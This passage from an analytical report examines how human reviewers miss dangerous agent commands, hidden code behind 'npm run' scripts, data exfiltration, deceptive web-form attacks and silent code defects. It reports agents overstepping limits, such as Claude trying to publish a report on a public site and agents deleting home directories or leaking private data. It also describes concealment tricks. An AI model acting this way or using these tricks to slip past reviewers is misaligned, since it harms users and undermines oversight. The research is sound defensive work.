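The formula also assumes the reviewer has already looked at the evidence, which takes time. Suppose reading each prompt carefully takes ten extra seconds and raises the chance of catching a dangerous command by 50 percentage points. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer would have to read 2,000 prompts to stop one additional dangerous command, which takes about five and a half hours. That is worthwhile if the average miss would mean losing more than a day's work, but a reviewer who has never had an accident may understandably stop reading.

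Low prevalence also makes a reviewer's decisions less informative. For example, a reviewer might see 100,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous, and block 14% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the harmless ones. The first rate is close to the testers' hit rate, and the second is close to the rejection rate in Claude Code.

- The reviewer blocks 14 dangerous commands and 2,997 harmless ones, so only about one blocked prompt in 200 is dangerous.
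- The reviewer approves 86 dangerous commands and 96,903 harmless ones. About one approved command in 1,130 is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before the review.

An approval from this reviewer is therefore almost no help in judging whether a command is safe. Since nearly every block turns out to have been unnecessary, the reviewer also learns to block less. The prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies with the agent and the task.

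### Long sessions and repeated prompts

Research on long periods of watching began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock-like device for the occasional moments when its hand moved two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

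Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline (cited in Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging people to pay special attention had no effect. If the same is true of permission prompts, telling users to review each command carefully won't help much.

Researchers still disagree about what changes when people keep watch for a long time. Studies often find that people become more reluctant to report a signal. Some also find a loss of sensitivity, but this can be a statistical artefact. When people make almost no false alarms, a stricter threshold lowers their hits but can't lower their false alarms much further, which looks like reduced sensitivity. People may also stop looking for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms.

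Klein and Feltmate also describe how people may at first overestimate how often signals will appear, then adjust their responses to the rate they encounter. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. It fits the testers quite well, since a tester who starts out mildly suspicious and then sees 50 harmless commands in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

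The parallel with Mackworth's task is imperfect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in vigilance experiments is usually brief, whereas in medical screening the image stays until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so the testers can't have missed the command by looking away at the wrong moment, though someone watching an agent's actions scroll past could easily miss one that way.

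People also respond less and less to a stimulus that keeps returning without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues measured this with brain scans while people viewed security warnings. The response had already weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023). It weakened more for security warnings than for ordinary software messages. Varying a warning's appearance slows the decline. Habits can carry over, so a developer who has learned to dismiss one agent's prompts may dismiss another's.

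People do heed some warnings. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a finding that, across more than 25 million browser warnings, users avoided the malicious or phishing site around 75–90% of the time. This is probably because browsers show these warnings only for sites already flagged as suspicious, so dangerous pages are common among those that trigger a warning even though they are rare on the web. A permission prompt, by contrast, usually appears because of the type of action, whether or not the action looks suspicious.

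Asking less often can therefore raise the share of blocks that are correct. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what they can reach, reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. If none of the removed prompts were dangerous, the share of dangerous prompts among the rest would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 160. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, about 1 in 35 blocked prompts would be dangerous, instead of 1 in 200. This only works if the sandbox is set up correctly.

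### Which kinds of action does rarity hide most?

Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the game, where threats were always common, directly measures how far detection falls when threats are rare. The best indirect evidence comes from an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these kinds appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* based this analysis on millions of trials. The items differed in more than frequency, but the result suggests that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears, not just to how often they find any target.

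Rarity doesn't always make people miss more. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Overtly destructive commands may also be no easier to miss when they are rare, since a reviewer who reads one can often recognise the danger without looking further.

If the threshold rose equally for every kind of command, detection wouldn't fall much further in some categories than in others. A rise of 1.5 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the average hit rates of the players and the testers, would reduce detection of the game's destructive commands from 88% to about 38%, and detection of scope violations from 65% to about 13%. Both would fall by about 50 percentage points, although the reviewer would then be almost three times as likely to catch a destructive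 command as a scope violation.

If rarity also made people stop looking sooner, detection would fall more for some kinds of risky action than for others. It should fall most for hidden code, because the danger lies outside the prompt. It should also fall sharply for scope violations and exfiltration, since they often use familiar commands such as `cat` and `curl`, which the reviewer may have approved dozens of times that day. The effect on covert changes is harder to predict. An edit to the crontab is unusual enough that it might stand out, but a changed setting among many ordinary file edits probably wouldn't.

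This ordering is an inference from other kinds of search. Anthropic's method could test it directly if the experimenters randomly chose the kind of dangerous command for each tester and also swapped in harmless look-alikes to measure false alarms.

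## What can a reviewer tell from the text of a command?

A reviewer can reject `rm -rf /` just by recognizing it, since the command is notorious and almost nobody has an innocent reason to run it. But `npm run analyze` shows only the name of a script in another file, and that script could do anything the user's account can do.

The ratio L from the previous section makes this difference more precise. For a reviewer who reads only the command, the evidence is the text:

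L = P(text | dangerous action) / P(text | harmless action)

Let L be how many times more likely an agent is to propose a given command when the action is dangerous than when it is harmless. Harmless uses of `rm -rf /` are so rare that L is enormous, and the command is probably dangerous even if very few actions are. If an agent is equally likely to propose `npm run analyze` whether or not somebody has tampered with the script, L is 1, and reading the command doesn't help the reviewer judge the danger. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, blocking that command makes sense only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The same threshold applies to every harmless `npm run` command, so a reviewer who never opens the script can only approve them all or block some at random.

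### The three `npm run` commands in the game

The browser game contained three threats of this form, and scalex.dev lists all three among the most-missed commands.

| Command | Miss rate | Rank among 37 threats |
|---|---|---|
| `npm run analyze` | 64.7% | 1st |
| `npm run setup` | 48.0% | 4th |
| `npm run deploy` | 44.9% | 8th |

Reviewers missed these commands 52.5% of the time overall, across 9,482 decisions, so chance could have shifted the rate by only about one percentage point. The bigger limitation is that all three commands use the same trick and come from the same author, so other kinds of hidden code might be easier or harder to catch.

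Treating the `npm run` commands as a separate category changes the game's ranking:

| Kind of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | 11.7% |
| Persistent mutation | 23.8% |
| Exfiltration or code execution, without `npm run` | 28.4% |
| Scope violations | 35.0% |
| `npm run` commands | 52.5% |

Without the three `npm run` commands, which hide their code, exfiltration is 4.6 points from persistent mutation instead of 9.6. If players had the same false-alarm rate for every kind of command, their sensitivity (d′) would be 0.62 lower for the remaining exfiltration commands than for destructive commands, and 1.25 lower for the `npm run` commands. These three commands therefore account for most of the apparent extra difficulty of detecting exfiltration compared with other threats that aren't obvious.

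Hidden code isn't the only thing that players found hard, though. Five threats of other kinds had higher miss rates than `npm run deploy`.

### Why players approved a script they could see

Players could judge `npm run analyze` without opening `package.json`, because the history log above the prompt showed the whole script, including the `curl` command that uploaded the size report.

Players blocked this command 35.3% of the time, so at most that share of decisions came from players who read the script, recognised the upload and blocked the command because of it. The true share is probably lower, since some players blocked nearly everything. If players who didn't understand the script still blocked the command 20% of the time, only about 19% of the decisions came from players who did understand it.

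scalex.dev suggests that players didn't read the log closely, which seems likely in a 60-second game. But some may have read the script without knowing what the `curl` options do. Others may have understood it and decided that sending a size report to what looked like a tracking service was no great harm.

Players may also have learned from the game to trust `npm run`. One player on Hacker News complained that the game marked them wrong for blocking `npm run build`. Another replied that this command can run arbitrary code too. A player who lost points for blocking one `npm run` command would have good reason to approve the next. This is only one player's report, and the developer changed the game during its run, so we don't know how many players had the same experience.

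The names of the scripts may matter too. "Analyze" sounds read-only, while "deploy" sounds like a step with consequences, and players missed "analyze" about 20 points more often. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions said they were more comfortable granting read-only access, and 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. `npm run analyze` gives no sign of any of these, even if the script does all three. A quarter of the respondents also said they focus on the command or the title of a request, which is the least informative part here. The names are only one possible explanation, however, because the scripts behind the three commands may also have differed in how suspicious they looked.

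The task is harder at work than in the game, because the relevant script may not appear next to the prompt. The game's launch post on scalex.dev describes how an agent could edit a file without approval and later ask to run it through an innocent-looking build command. The reviewer would have to connect that command with an edit the agent made much earlier. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Cursor could all write to project files without asking by default.

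A developer who checks all the agent's code might catch the edit itself. But many developers review the finished code after the agent has run it. Developers who review code carefully also aren't necessarily careful about commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully review most or all generated code said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and chance could easily explain the difference.

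### Other ways to hide code

Many everyday commands run code that the reviewer can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. A developer might run `cargo build` 20 times a day to build programs written in Rust, and the same command can also run code from outside packages. In the study's example, a malicious package uses the build to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and to change the user's shell settings.

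The evidence of a typosquatted package is in the text of the command, but a reviewer can spot it only if they remember the correct spelling. A developer who has never used the real package has nothing to compare the name with.

Long one-line commands also show everything, but the important part is hard to spot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt that Codex generated when a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The command checks that the file exists, prepares an error message, replaces the word and then searches for the result. Only the replacement changes anything. Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part that edits files in place, so a user who accepted would no longer review edits of this kind.

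An agent or attacker can also encode a command so that people can't read it. The launch post on scalex.dev gives a harmless example, in which a string of random-looking letters is decoded and run directly in the shell. A reviewer can't tell what the hidden command does, but can still find the method suspicious, because developers rarely have a reason to run commands this way. In terms of L, the encoded command is easier to reject than `npm run analyze`, even though it is harder to read. Hidden code is most dangerous when harmless commands hide their code in the same way.

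Finding the code that a command runs may take several steps. The Hacker News commenter who criticised `npm run build` pointed out that malicious code could be in `package.json`, in a file that its build script calls, or in a package that this file loads. A reviewer who checks only `package.json` might wrongly conclude that the command is safe.

The search also takes time. Suppose tracing a script takes two minutes, which is a guess, rather than the ten seconds per prompt assumed in the previous section. A reviewer would then spend about 67 hours to catch one additional dangerous command, instead of five and a half. So a sensible developer might read every command and still not trace every script.

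Coding agents have similar trouble with hidden effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gave them 11 routine tasks, such as cleaning up build files, in which the command also did hidden damage. The damage was in a single readable script in three tasks, in compiled programs without source code in another three, and in chains of scripts in the others. Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. Codex asked for permission in every task, but its prompts showed the command without the damage it would do, so the researchers didn't count asking as a success. An automated program answered the prompts, so the test doesn't directly measure how people respond, but it shows that a user can receive a prompt before every harmful command and still get no useful warning.

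### Approving an interpreter in advance

Some users are never asked to approve hidden code because they have already approved the program that runs it. For example, the Claude Code rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with `python`. Python runs whatever code it is given, and that code can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs, so the rule approves far more than its text suggests. Anthropic describes such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command.

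Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who have written a rule. About 48% of users had approved practically everything if the percentages refer to all users, or about 24% if they refer only to those with a rule. The practice was spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

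These rules are convenient because a coding agent may run Python dozens of times in a session to test its work. But they let the kind of command that reviewers find hardest to judge run without review. Suppose half of all dangerous hidden code runs through an interpreter that the user has approved, and the user would catch half of the rest. The user would then stop only a quarter of the dangerous hidden code, although their hit rate at the prompts would still be 50%.

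Anthropic has since reduced this problem. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that are broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so the classifier checks these commands too. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

Narrow approvals have a related weakness. A user who tells an agent not to ask again about `npm run analyze` approves the text of the command. If somebody later changes the script it runs, the text stays the same and the approval still applies.

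### When destruction is hard to recognise

Reviewers are good at recognizing `rm -rf /` as destructive, but not at recognizing destructive commands in general. *ShellVis* (2026) describes a script that sorts photos into folders by year, using the command `mv $f $year`. `mv` moves or renames files, `$f` stands for a photo and `$year` for the year the user took it. If the photo is from 2022 and a folder named "2022" exists, the command moves the photo there. If the folder doesn't exist, the command renames the photo to "2022", and the next photo from that year overwrites it. A reviewer can't tell from the text which will happen. The paper presents a prototype that runs such scripts on a protected copy of the files and shows the effect of each line.

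A safe command and a destructive one can differ by only a pair of quotation marks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell treats an unquoted `~` as the path to that directory. A reviewer who knew about the file might have been less suspicious than one who didn't, since the command appeared to match the task.

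Other commands are dangerous only in certain circumstances. `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which is harmless if the developer has saved everything but can destroy a day's work if they haven't. Anthropic now tells its classifier what state the project is in before such a command runs. After Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by providing more context of this kind. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks and a separate set fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that the text alone is often not enough, although the test involved a model rather than human reviewers.

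Agents also do a lot of damage without deleting anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks. In 44% of them, the agent overwrote or otherwise changed files, for example by replacing working code with placeholders. Deletions made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%. A reviewer who watches for `rm` would miss many of the most common cases, and might also block harmless deletions, as players of the game did with `rm -rf dist/`.

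The other 83 of the study's 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not demonstrably caused harm. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come from public sources, mostly GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

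Of the 105 reports that involved problems with user review, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved unclear prompts, so six evidently involved both. In most of the 105 cases, the wording of the prompt probably made no difference, because nobody was reading prompts.

These figures don't show how often people detect dangerous commands, because a user who blocks one prevents the damage and has little reason to write a report. The 31 cases could come from 100 unclear prompts or from a million. The collection also favours damage that people notice. In the reports that mention whether the user was aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, but people who never notice a problem can't report it.

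### How well can developers predict what a command does?

Nobody seems to have measured directly how accurately developers predict the effects of shell commands. In the closest experiment, 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and the experiment compared two kinds of these. Some were visibly wrong, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Others looked fine unless the reviewer connected them with an earlier step, such as the agent putting forbidden data into a file with an ordinary name.

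One group of 20 people saw the exact request, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. They approved 10 of 40 requests (25%) that were visibly wrong and 29 of 80 (36%) that depended on earlier steps. The 11-point difference fits the pattern in the game, but chance could easily produce it in such a small sample. The gap might be larger for reviewers without a log, who could not connect the request to earlier steps.

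Interviews with experienced shell users suggest that they often don't trust their own predictions of what a command will do. *ShellVis* recruited seven people with between one and 20 years of experience. Three put `echo` in front of potentially destructive commands to print them instead of running them. Another participant, reading a complicated command written by someone else, thought they knew what a search pattern did but weren't sure until they saw its output. The participants were few and probably sympathetic to the tool, and the study didn't count how often they predicted correctly. Still, they learned what commands do by testing them, whereas someone reviewing a permission prompt has to decide before seeing any result.

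Asking developers how confident they are is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% of 115 respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, but 62.6% also doubted that agents always do what they claim. Some interviewees in the same study were confident only about results they could observe.

Explanations could help reviewers, but people can feel helped by an explanation without understanding the command. *RACONTEUR* (2024) introduced a tool that uses a language model to explain shell commands. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each explanation helped them understand the command and decide whether it was malicious. A clear but wrong explanation could score well on such a scale.

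Research on reading ordinary code offers a better design. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) gave 50 computer science students 12 questions about short pieces of Python or JavaScript. Each student saw every piece at one of five levels of obfuscation, which means rewriting code to make it hard to read. The students had 75 minutes and couldn't run the code or look anything up.

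A similar experiment with shell commands could ask developers which files a command will change and what data it will send off the machine. Some would see only the command, while others would also see the script it runs. If the developers who saw the script predicted the effects well given plenty of time, the game's players probably missed `npm run analyze` because they didn't read the log. If they still did badly, showing reviewers the script wouldn't be enough.

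## Why do people miss data leaving the system?

A developer who can predict exactly what a command will do may still not know whether it leaks data. The same upload can be theft or a routine delivery, depending on where the file goes and what it contains. This may be one reason players of the browser game missed 33.4% of the threats in the category that includes exfiltration.

There is also little to notice afterwards. When an agent copies a folder to a stranger's server, the original stays where it was, so programs that need it keep working, whereas they would fail if the agent had deleted it. The project still builds, the tests still pass, and the agent reports that it has finished. The owner may learn of the leak only when somebody uses the data, perhaps months later. The delay matters because some leaks are partly repairable. Nobody can cancel a leaked medical record, but a developer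 can cancel a stolen access key once they know that somebody has it.

The transfer looks like other traffic. In an ordinary session, a coding agent downloads packages, calls web services and sends code to a shared server. A reviewer who treated all outgoing data as suspicious would interrupt much of this work.

### The same push to a private or a public repository

`git push origin main` sends a project's latest saved changes to a shared copy, or repository, on another computer. Pushing a team's code to its private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one leaks it. The command doesn't show which kind of repository will receive the code. "Origin" is a nickname for an address stored in the project's settings, and even the full address doesn't show whether the repository is private or public. Its owner can change that without changing the address. The command also doesn't list the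 files it will send.

Anthropic has changed auto mode's classifier for this reason. Before a push runs, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and follows explicit rules about where secrets and confidential information may go. A person at a permission prompt would have to look up the same facts by hand.

Knowing only whether the content is confidential, or only whether the repository is public, doesn't help a reviewer much. As an invented example, suppose one push in 10 contains something confidential, one in 20 goes to a public repository, and the two are unrelated. One push in 200 is then a leak. A reviewer who blocks every push with confidential content will catch every leak, but 95% of the blocks will be false alarms. Blocking every push to a public repository would also catch every leak, but with 90% false alarms.

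An agent can also change where it sends data partway through a legitimate task. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. A user who had already approved the first upload might have mistaken the second request for a retry.

### Accepting a message that gives too much away

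An agent can expose sensitive information while running ordinary commands for a harmless request, even with no attacker involved. For this reason, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 realistic tasks without an attacker, in a joint evaluation by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes. Their evaluation was of agents, but an earlier experiment tested whether people catch this kind of leak.

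Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave 300 US adults one of six everyday writing tasks, along with invented emails, notes or calendar entries to draw on. Participants first wrote the message they would normally send. They then read an agent's version and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both were good. The survey didn't mention privacy until they had chosen. Every one of the agent's messages disclosed something sensitive:

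| Task | What the agent's message disclosed | Harmful information disclosed in people's own drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Update colleagues on Slack | The user's financial hardships | 42% |
| Post about a trip on Facebook | Detailed travel plans | 23% |
| Help a friend who is seeking a job | Another candidate's traumatic experience | 3% |
| Post as a therapist on Facebook | Details of a patient's recovery | 21% |
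| Tell your mother about work | Confidential company information | 3% |
| Post as a book editor on Facebook | Inside information about a coming release | 2% |

Nearly half of the participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. Afterwards, participants learned who would receive each sensitive item and whom it concerned, and rated how harmful it would be to disclose. The right-hand column counts only items the participant rated as harmful. According to the study, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of this information on average, compared with 38.4% for the versions they preferred, or 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's version. Counting it that way is reasonable because a user with no objection would normally let the agent send its draft.

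Both of the higher figures look too high, however. Fifty-eight of the people who accepted the agent's message later rated nothing in it as harmful, so by the study's definition they leaked nothing, but the totals seem to count them as leaking everything. The study's results for separate groups of participants imply that disclosure still roughly doubled, from 15.7% to about 29%, or to about 35% with the "both are good" answers.

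The agents ran on models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study is weak evidence of how often current agents would write such messages. The finding about people is more likely to still hold, because it concerns what they do when they see a message that leaks data.

### Overlooking a disclosure or not minding it

Those 58 people are a reminder that accepting a leak doesn't always mean missing it. Zhang and colleagues sorted participants by what they chose, the reasons they gave, their trust in the agent and what they later considered harmful:

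| Response to the agent's message | Later saw harm in the disclosure | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it and cited privacy | Yes | 85 |
| Rejected it for other reasons | Yes | 38 |
| Rejected it for other reasons | No | 22 |
| Accepted it | Yes | 64 |
| Accepted it | No | 58 |
| Had disclosed the same harmful information in their own draft | Yes | 29 |

Four people fitted none of the groups. The 64 people who accepted the message and later saw harm in it are the clearest cases of overlooking a disclosure. More than half of them praised the agent's version because its extra detail made it seem useful and accurate. That detail presumably often included the sensitive information, so the leak may have made the message more attractive.

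Of the 216 people who eventually saw some harm, 85 (39%) had rejected the message and mentioned privacy before anyone raised the subject. This is the closest the study comes to a detection rate. It may be too low, since some people may have noticed the disclosure without mentioning it. Asking directly about harm may also have led people to object to things they didn't really mind.

The overall rejection rate would be a worse measure of whether people notice leaks, because it includes sixty people who rejected the message without citing privacy. They typically rejected it because it didn't sound like them, and might have accepted a leaking message that did. Every agent message contained a leak, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate or sensitivity (d′), which depends on it.

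A disclosure can be harmful even if the person who approves it doesn't mind it, because it may hurt someone else. Participants rated leaks of their own personal information as more harmful than social media posts that exposed a patient or an employer. One participant, writing as a therapist, named the patient in their own draft. A company that relies on employees to approve an agent's messages therefore can't assume they will protect its secrets, or its customers', as carefully as their own.

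People may catch a disclosure more often when the request names it. Yan's participants read plain-language requests and mostly blocked the public post about their travels. Unlike participants in the study where 48% accepted a leaking message, they didn't have to find the disclosure inside a well-written paragraph, but the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

### Giving data to a deceptive page

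People also disclose data when they fill in web forms themselves. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, including airline and health service sites, and made six versions of each page, each with a different kind of attack. They tested six agents on all 234 pages. They also had 39 people do six tasks each, one with each kind of attack. The participants didn't supervise an agent, so the study measured how easily the pages fooled people and is only indirect evidence of how well people would catch an agent's mistakes.

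| Attack | What the page did | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-print injection | Justified a request for unrelated sensitive data in a privacy policy | 90% |
| Stealing private information | Added a field for irrelevant data, such as a credit score | 74% |
| Unaligned behaviour | Linked to a phishing page that asked for sensitive data | 38% |
| Deceptive default | Switched on a paid membership in advance | 77% or 36% |
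| Manipulative friction | Used emotional language to sell a paid membership | 69% or 67% |
| Denial of service | Included a link that froze the page | 10% |

Two rows have two figures because the results table and the text give different figures. The difference is small for manipulative friction but large for the deceptive default, so it isn't clear whether most people fell for the deceptive default or avoided it.

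Three of the attacks collected data. The extra field was in a form that people were already filling in, and 74% entered the data. The phishing link opened a new page, a more visible break from the task, and only 38% followed it and entered data. The fine print included a reason for the request, such as identity verification. Of the 39 participants, 38 accepted the policy and 35 went on to enter the data. These results fit the idea that people miss disclosures that look like part of the task, though the phishing attack also needed an extra step to succeed.

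These rates may be higher than in real life. Participants played a fictional person and had that person's credit score and insurance number in front of them. The instructions deliberately didn't say which details to enter, and participants had to finish each task before moving on. But the researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations. The sample is small, so the true rate for the extra field could be anywhere from about 59% to 85%.

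Before and after each task, participants rated how willing they would be to let an agent do it. Their answers didn't change significantly after any of the six attacks. They hadn't seen an agent fail, and many probably didn't realise the page had fooled them, so they had little reason to change their minds. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' participants lost trust after learning exactly what the agent had disclosed. Among the 85 who had objected on privacy grounds, median trust fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale. People who don't notice a leak may therefore keep delegating the same kind of task.

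### Disclosure through clicks

An agent can also reveal something about its user without writing it anywhere. In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop on Amazon and eBay for invented users whose instructions mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In their running example, a recently divorced user with diabetes wants glucose test strips. The agent types only "glucose test strips" into the search box but then clicks a filter for divorce party supplies. The shop can record that click and infer the divorce.

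In the Amazon runs, GPT-4o with the agent software Browser-Use made 905 explicit disclosures through behaviour such as clicking and scrolling, about ten per shopping task, and 182 through typed text. On eBay, the same model and software disclosed more through text (58 times) than through behaviour (28 times). A language model counted the disclosures. Some of the facts disclosed were trivial, such as a preference for Bluetooth, so the totals don't measure harm.

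Roh and colleagues measured what agents do and had no human reviewers. Most of the Amazon disclosures happened through clicks rather than messages, so a reviewer who read every outgoing message would not have seen them. Each click also looks like ordinary shopping. To catch these disclosures, a reviewer would have to remember everything the agent knows about the user and work out what a stranger could infer from each step.

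### Approval after the agent has opened the source

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing the user a completed form before the agent submits it often comes too late, although this check seems safer because the user can see everything the website will receive. Suppose a user wants to return a purchase and gives the agent the item's name, the purchase date and the reason, but the form also asks for an order number.

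1. The agent looks for the number in the user's shopping account, although the user didn't offer the account as a source.
2. On the way, it opens pages with the order history and payment details. Their contents enter its working context, the text that the model draws on when it chooses its next step.
3. The form suggests that further details would help, and the agent fills in optional fields with what it has found.
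4. The user sees the completed form and approves or denies it.

For each scenario, the researchers defined a set of details about other people, such as family members or travelling companions. Across three kinds of agent software, agents that completed the task submitted an average of 39% of these details.

By the fourth step, according to Cheong and colleagues, the user is only confirming a form that already looks complete. They recommend that people oversee which sources the agent opens, but they didn't test this argument on human reviewers. The argument covers two disclosures. The first happens when private data enters the agent's context, and the user can't undo that when approving the form. The second happens when the website receives the data, which the user can still prevent by deleting a field.

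The paper's countermeasure shows that a late check can work. A second model compared the completed form with the material the user had provided and cleared any optional field containing information not in that material. This removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosure without reducing the number of completed tasks. Some information still got through because the checker did not clear required fields, and GPT-5.4 had put an employer's name and a job title in one of them. A person could in principle make the same comparison, but they would have to remember what they gave the agent and question additions that are accurate and seem helpful.

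When an agent's model runs on a company's servers, whatever the agent reads, including any file it opens, also goes to that company. People may find this disclosure harder to recognise than one where the agent sends data to someone, because they may think of a leak only as something the agent sends. For *PrivWeb* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 15 people in China who were familiar with agents that operate websites and apps, and many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared. Eleven of the 15 had a master's degree or doctorate, so typical users may well know less.

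## Why do silent changes go unnoticed?

Unlike a leak, a covert change leaves evidence on the user's computer. The extra line in the crontab or the faulty function stays in its file, where anyone who opens the file can see it. People still miss these changes, largely because nothing gives them a reason to look.

Suppose an agent writes a function that adds up what each gym member owes. If the agent leaves out a bracket, the program stops with an error and the developer looks for the cause. If it forgets to subtract refunds, the mistake does more harm because some members pay too much, but the program runs and the totals look reasonable, so nothing prompts the developer to check.

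### An experiment with silent and visible defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function and put it straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run a set of checks whose contents they couldn't see. The code had to pass these checks before they could move on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

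Every participant worked through two rounds of three tasks, with one task of each type per round:

- The agent wrote correct code, which passed the checks.
- The agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but still passed.
- The agent's code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues write that people readily identified the visible failures but don't give a percentage, which would mean little anyway because the comment pointed to the problem and nobody could move on until the checks passed. The researchers also don't report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, so we can't calculate sensitivity (d′).

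Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because between rounds participants saw which of their solutions had failed. One participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on.

### Which defects people missed

The overall rate hides large differences between the six tasks:

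| What the function should do | What the agent got wrong | Fixed by | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading in the log, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
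| Build a queue from a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge tags regardless of capital letters | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The mistake with back-to-back classes came from a single comparison, `<=` instead of `<`. It merges a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 into one block from 9 to 11, which looks plausible on a timetable. A missing refund is easier to catch because anyone who thinks about billing is likely to think of refunds. Only about 12 people saw each defect, but a difference between one and nine is unlikely to be due to chance. The 39% average therefore depends a lot on which defects the researchers chose.

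Participants rarely realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and seeing their first-round mistakes didn't make their confidence noticeably more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kaufman and colleagues in which programmers were overconfident and poor at judging AI-written assertions, which are statements in code that test whether a condition holds.

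### Where the checking went wrong

Most participants did check the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond running the supplied checks. The researchers traced how far each attempt got before the participant handed over faulty code:

| What happened | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks | 23 |
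| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

A generic check might mean rerunning the example from the task description, or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. These checks often fail because correct and faulty code give the same result. The billing task shows why, with invented amounts:

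| Test | Correct total | Total with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

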